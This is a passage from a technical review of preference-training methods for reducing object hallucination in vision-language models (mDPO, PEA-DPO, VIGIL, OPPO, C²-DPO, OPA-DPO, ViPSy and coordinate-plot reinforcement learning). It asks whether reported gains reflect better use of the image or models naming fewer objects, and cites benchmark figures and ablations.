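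The LLaVA result is better evidence of grounding. False objects fell from about 4.1 to 2.4 per 100 annotated objects, while real ones rose slightly. Ending descriptions early could not produce both changes. But mDPO's coverage was 2.7 points lower than ordinary DPO's. To isolate the benefit of the two added losses, researchers would have to cut the DPO model's descriptions short until its coverage matched mDPO's.

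On MMHalBench, half of mDPO's advantage over ordinary DPO on the Bunny model came from one of the eight question types, the 12 questions that assume something false about the image. Answers to these questions had an average rating of 1.50 with DPO and 4.17 with mDPO. Rejecting a false premise may require looking at the image, but a model that had become more willing to contradict the question would also improve. Ruling this out would require matching questions with true premises.

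### Which image to compare with

Removing the image loss made mDPO much less effective. With all three losses, 27.0 percent of Bunny's descriptions on Object HalBench contained a false object. This rose to 40.3 percent without the image loss, 34.3 percent without the anchor and 44.3 percent without either. Wang and colleagues do not report coverage for these versions, so the ablation does not show whether the image loss improved the model's use of the image or made it name fewer objects.

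The choice of the second image also mattered. When Wang and colleagues replaced the crop with a random photograph, the rate was 40.7 percent, no better than without the image loss. They suggest that a random photograph is too easy to tell apart from the right one. Another possibility is that the crop helps partly because it is visibly damaged. On MMHalBench, however, random photographs raised the average rating to 2.81, from 2.36 without the image loss.

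PEA-DPO, from Feng and colleagues, selects its damaged images more carefully. It makes 30 copies of each image, masks a random 9 percent of each copy, and uses CLIP to find the copy whose content differs most from the original. That copy's mask presumably hides something important. The version they tested also drops the reference model, averages log-probabilities over the tokens of an answer, and ignores a pair once its margins reach set targets.

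With LLaVA-1.5-7B, CHAIR on AMBER fell from 7.8 to 1.9 percent and coverage fell from 51.0 to 46.7. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the model became slightly conservative and avoids uncertain claims. To show that it was not merely saying less, they report a recall of 52.3 percent on Object HalBench, compared with 43.3 and 54.5 for two other tuned models. They do not give the base model's recall, which is needed to measure the loss.

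Lee's figures allow a rough comparison at equal coverage. Stopping the base model early enough to reduce its AMBER coverage to about 46.6 percent lowered CHAIR from 7.5 to about 4.7. Early stopping could therefore account for about half of PEA-DPO's improvement. Some of the rest probably comes from the preference pairs, which Feng and colleagues took from RLAIF-V. RLAIF-V, which does not compare images in training, scores 3.0 on CHAIR at 50.4 percent coverage.

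For the tuned 13-billion-parameter model, they report a CHAIR of 2.9 percent and coverage of 50.0. They list the same AMBER scores for the untuned 7B and 13B models, which looks like a copying error. A separate test of the untuned 13B model, described below, gave a CHAIR of 6.8 and coverage of 51.9. Against those figures, tuning lowered the 13B model's coverage by only about two points.

Removing the image loss raised CHAIR from 1.9 percent to either 2.5 or 4.2; the ablation's labels do not make clear which version lacks the loss. A comparison of different ways of damaging the image is more useful. Training against a completely black image gave 2.4 percent, masking random blocks gave 2.8, and rotating the image gave 2.6, although rotation leaves most of the content visible. Hiding the most informative regions was best at 1.9, but it improved on rotation by only 0.7 points, out of a total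 reduction of 5.9.

### Learning to detect damage

A model can lower the image loss without connecting any particular claim to the picture. Suppose it learns that crops and masks are unusual, and makes every description 4 nats more probable given an intact picture than a damaged one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the image loss falls from 0.69 to 0.51. In the boat example, the correct description and the one with invented fishing poles both gain 4 nats, so the model's preference between them is unchanged.

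A derivation by Feng and colleagues shows where this happens. The image-dependent part of the margin differs between the two pictures by

$$\Delta_m(m) - \Delta_m(m') = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m, q)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m', q)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid m, q)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid m', q)}$$

The image loss increases only the first term. Feng and colleagues treat the second as less important, but if the model has learned to detect damage, both terms grow equally and cancel. Changes in wording can lower the DPO loss at the same time, so a model could satisfy the whole objective without improving its grounding. An image-swap test with two undamaged photographs would reveal this.

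*Staying VIGILant* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents VIGIL, a method that leaves the image intact. VIGIL runs the model twice on the same image, and in the second run it blocks the connections through which the words of the question and answer draw on the image. The loss rewards the model for making the preferred answer more probable in the normal run than in the blocked one. The paper reports improvements on models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and says that the models also became better at locating described objects without training on locations.

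VIGIL removes visible damage as a clue but still compares a normal state with an artificial one. A model could lower the probability of every answer whenever the connections are blocked, and the rejected answer does not appear in this part of the loss either. The improvement in locating objects is more persuasive, because a general response to the blocking would not help a model find the right part of a picture.

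### What happens when the enlarged region is wrong

Zou and colleagues' method, OPPO, uses three views of each picture: the original, a noisy copy, and a copy that enlarges the regions the model weights most when it reads the question. The loss rewards the model for making a correct answer more probable as the view improves. In a control much like Shrestha and colleagues' experiments with the wrong image regions, they shifted the enlargement at random so that it magnified irrelevant regions.

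On Object HalBench, 11.3 percent of untuned LLaVA-NeXT's descriptions contained a false object. Training without the image comparison lowered this to 9.0 percent. Training with it lowered the rate to 7.5 percent when the wrong regions were enlarged and 4.3 percent when the right ones were. About a third of the benefit of comparing images therefore remained with the wrong regions, and the other two thirds depended on enlarging the right ones. This is better evidence of grounding than the VQA methods had. However, coverage is again missing for the control, and both versions included the noisy copy.

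Another of their measurements points the other way. They recorded how much training widened the gap in log-probability between accurate and hallucinated text, with and without the image:

| Training | Change with the image | Change without the image | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +0.44 | +0.53 | −0.09 |
| OPPO | +0.50 | +0.51 | −0.01 |

If both columns describe the same text, the last column is the change in the image-dependent part of the margin. Zou and colleagues interpret the slightly smaller change without the image as a sign that OPPO relies less on language. OPPO preserved the image-dependent part better than DPO did but did not increase it, and the wording alone could account for the whole increase in the model's preference for accurate text.

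Other tests by Zou and colleagues also suggest that these methods have limits. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, mDPO lowered AMBER CHAIR by only 0.1 points, slightly less than ordinary DPO did. All three methods reduced accuracy on KIE-HVQA, a test of reading text in images that depends on close use of the image. Accuracy fell from 43.5 percent to 29.0 with DPO, 27.8 with mDPO and 31.6 with OPPO. Zou and colleagues attribute part of that drop to the test's long instructions, which tuned models may follow less well.

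### Rewarding a larger margin with richer context

C²-DPO, from Ko and colleagues, adds two terms to the DPO loss. The first rewards a higher Contextual Preference Gain (CPG), so that a caption in the prompt strengthens the preference for the correct answer. The second keeps that answer ahead when the caption is missing. With $x$ as the full input and $x'$ as the input without the caption, the loss is

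$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(x) - \lambda_c \log \sigma\big(\text{CPG}(x, x')\big) + \lambda_u\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(x')$$

where both weights are between 0.3 and 0.5.

Most of C²-DPO's advantage over DPO without captions came from adding captions to the training prompts, which ordinary DPO can also do. On Object HalBench, 16.1 percent of Qwen2-VL-2B's descriptions contained a false object before training. The rate was 6.0 percent after DPO without captions, 2.5 percent after DPO with captions, and 1.6 percent after C²-DPO. On the usual 300 images, the difference between the last two rates is about three descriptions. Both methods that used captions scored 2.7 percent on AMBER CHAIR.

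In a variant closer to mDPO, Ko and colleagues kept the caption and degraded the image instead. This variant produced a false object in 18.1 percent of AMBER descriptions with a noisy image and 18.2 percent with no image, compared with 17.5 percent for DPO with captions and 16.1 percent for standard C²-DPO. These differences could be chance, but they are no evidence that comparing images helped on AMBER. Ko and colleagues suggest that degrading the image weakens the comparison because it removes the evidence the answer should rest on.

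Lee did not run the equal-coverage comparison on C²-DPO or on V-DPO, another method that adds visual signals to the preference loss. Ko and colleagues do not report coverage, so a rough estimate like the one for PEA-DPO is not possible.

### Training on answers the model would write

The preference data can limit what a model learns from any of these losses. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, point out that a model may be very unlikely to write the corrected answers it is supposed to prefer. DPO penalises drift from the reference model, and its updates shrink once the preferred answer has become more likely relative to the rejected one, even if the preferred answer is still too improbable to appear. Across 200 heavily corrected answers, ordinary DPO hardly changed the average log-probability.

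Their method, OPA-DPO, samples answers from the model and has GPT-4V correct them with as few changes as possible. It then fine-tunes the model on the corrected answers and on reference answers, so that it becomes likely to write them. Preference training starts from this fine-tuned model, with the original sampled answers as the rejected ones. It also uses an image loss, with 30 percent of the pixels masked, and an anchor. These are the AMBER results after training on 4,800 examples:

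| Training | LLaVA-1.5-7B: CHAIR, coverage | LLaVA-1.5-13B: CHAIR, coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7, 51.6 | 6.8, 51.9 |
| Fine-tuning only | 5.6, 52.8 | 5.2, 54.1 |
| Preference training only | 3.8, 48.0 | 5.7, 50.4 |
| Both (OPA-DPO) | 2.2, 47.9 | 2.4, 48.3 |
| Both, without the image loss | 5.1, 50.7 | 3.2, 53.1 |

Fine-tuning the 7B model before the preference stage lowered its CHAIR from 3.8 to 2.2 percent at almost the same coverage, so naming fewer objects cannot explain that improvement. Fine-tuning alone lowered hallucination and raised coverage in both models. The preference stage then lowered hallucination further, but it also lowered coverage by about five or six points.

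This ablation is also the only one here that reports coverage with and without an image loss. With the image loss, the 13B model's descriptions mentioned about five fewer real objects per 100 in the pictures and only about 0.6 fewer false ones. The 7B model's mentioned about three fewer real objects and 1.6 fewer false ones. That looks more like hedging than better use of evidence. However, 16 to 17 percent of the descriptions ended in endless repetition without the image loss, compared with under 1 percent with it, so the versions differ in more than their use of the image.

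OPA-DPO also made the 7B model more likely to answer no. On POPE's adversarial set, accuracy fell from 84.9 to 82.6 percent, while the share of yes answers that were right rose from 89.1 to 95.6 percent. These figures imply that the share of questions the model answered yes fell from about 45 to 36 percent, and that the share of present objects it correctly confirmed fell from about 80 to 68 percent. RLAIF-V showed a similar pattern, and shifting the base model's threshold reproduced that pattern.

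Nam and Jeong (2026), in *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*, use visual comparison to build the preference data and then train with ordinary DPO. Their method, ViPSy, has the model caption a photograph several times and generates a new picture from each caption. A larger model compares these pictures with the photograph and lists the objects that recur. The original model then writes eight descriptions with this list as a guide, and the larger model picks the best and worst as a preference pair. DPO trains the original model on this pair without showing it the list.

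Using the model's own descriptions mattered more than using the list. LLaVA-1.5-7B's average over five hallucination measures fell from 25.2 to 3.7 with ViPSy, and to 7.1 with ViPSy but no list. When other models wrote the descriptions, the average was between 11.2 and 16.0, even with the list. Nam and Jeong do not report coverage, so some of the improvement may come from the model naming fewer objects.

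They did, however, test the image encoder separately, so hedging and prior suppression can't explain the results. After preference training, they froze the encoder and trained simple classifiers on its output, using two, four or eight examples per class. Accuracy rose in all nine comparisons, by 0.3 to 0.8 points. Recall in a test of labelling image regions rose from 34.7 to 35.9 percent. These gains are small next to the drop in hallucination. They compared the tuned encoder only with the untuned one, so any further training on similar pictures might have produced the same gains without the visual list.

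### Tasks that require looking

The strongest evidence that training can improve the use of an image comes from Ye and colleagues. In their experiments with ordinary geometry problems, training without images had produced more than half of a 3B model's gain. They then designed tasks that a model could not solve from the text alone. Each image is a plot of labelled points, and a typical question asks for the x-coordinate of the point with the smallest y-coordinate. That point is at (−1, −1) in one plot and at (6, −1) in the paired plot, so the answer to the same question changes from −1 to 6. Because the question does not name the point, the model has to find it before reading its position.

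Ye and colleagues made 2,880 training prompts from plots with 8 or 12 points and kept plots with 20 points for testing. Before training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered correctly on only 0.3 percent of attempts without the picture. With the picture, it answered most prompts correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others, so reinforcement learning could reward the correct attempts. Half of the reward was for a correct answer and half for the required format. The image encoder stayed frozen.

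On the 20-point plots, the share of targets that the model found and read correctly rose from 0.425 to 0.740 after 30 training steps and 0.875 after 100. It fell to zero when grey canvases replaced the test pictures. To test whether the model had learned from the training pictures, the researchers also trained copies on the same prompts with grey canvases, then tested them on real pictures. After 30 steps, the copies' accuracy had hardly changed, and training with real pictures was ahead by an average of 0.354 over four runs.

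A third condition is closer to ordinary preference data. Ye and colleagues kept the real pictures but added captions that contained the answer. The model earned nearly the full reward, yet its accuracy with the picture alone rose by only 0.120, compared with 0.323 when it was trained without captions. It learned much less about using the picture when text was enough to earn the reward. Preference pairs that differ in wording offer a similar shortcut.

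The skill carried over to other coordinate plots that Ye and colleagues had built before the training set. Accuracy on pairs of plots, where the model must answer both correctly, rose from 0.768 to 0.948. After 30 training steps, the gain was 0.162 with real pictures and 0.002 with grey ones. Results changed little on tables and on plots that marked the target with an arrow.

Training only on these plots lowered accuracy on ordinary visual questions from 0.509 to 0.419, mostly because of multiple-choice items. When one third of the training data was constructed plots and the rest was ordinary questions, accuracy on ordinary questions was 0.519, and the model still achieved more than 80 percent of the gain in finding targets.

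These experiments used simple plots, and the approach is untested on photographs. They also gave the model no reason to hedge, because a vague answer or a refusal could not earn the half of the reward given for correctness. A preference-tuning version would use both plots and both answers, with "−1" preferred for one picture and "6" for the other. The model could not then use wording or image damage to tell the preferred answers from the rejected ones. Training on descriptions of photographs would also have to penalise missing objects, or a model could avoid errors by leaving objects out.
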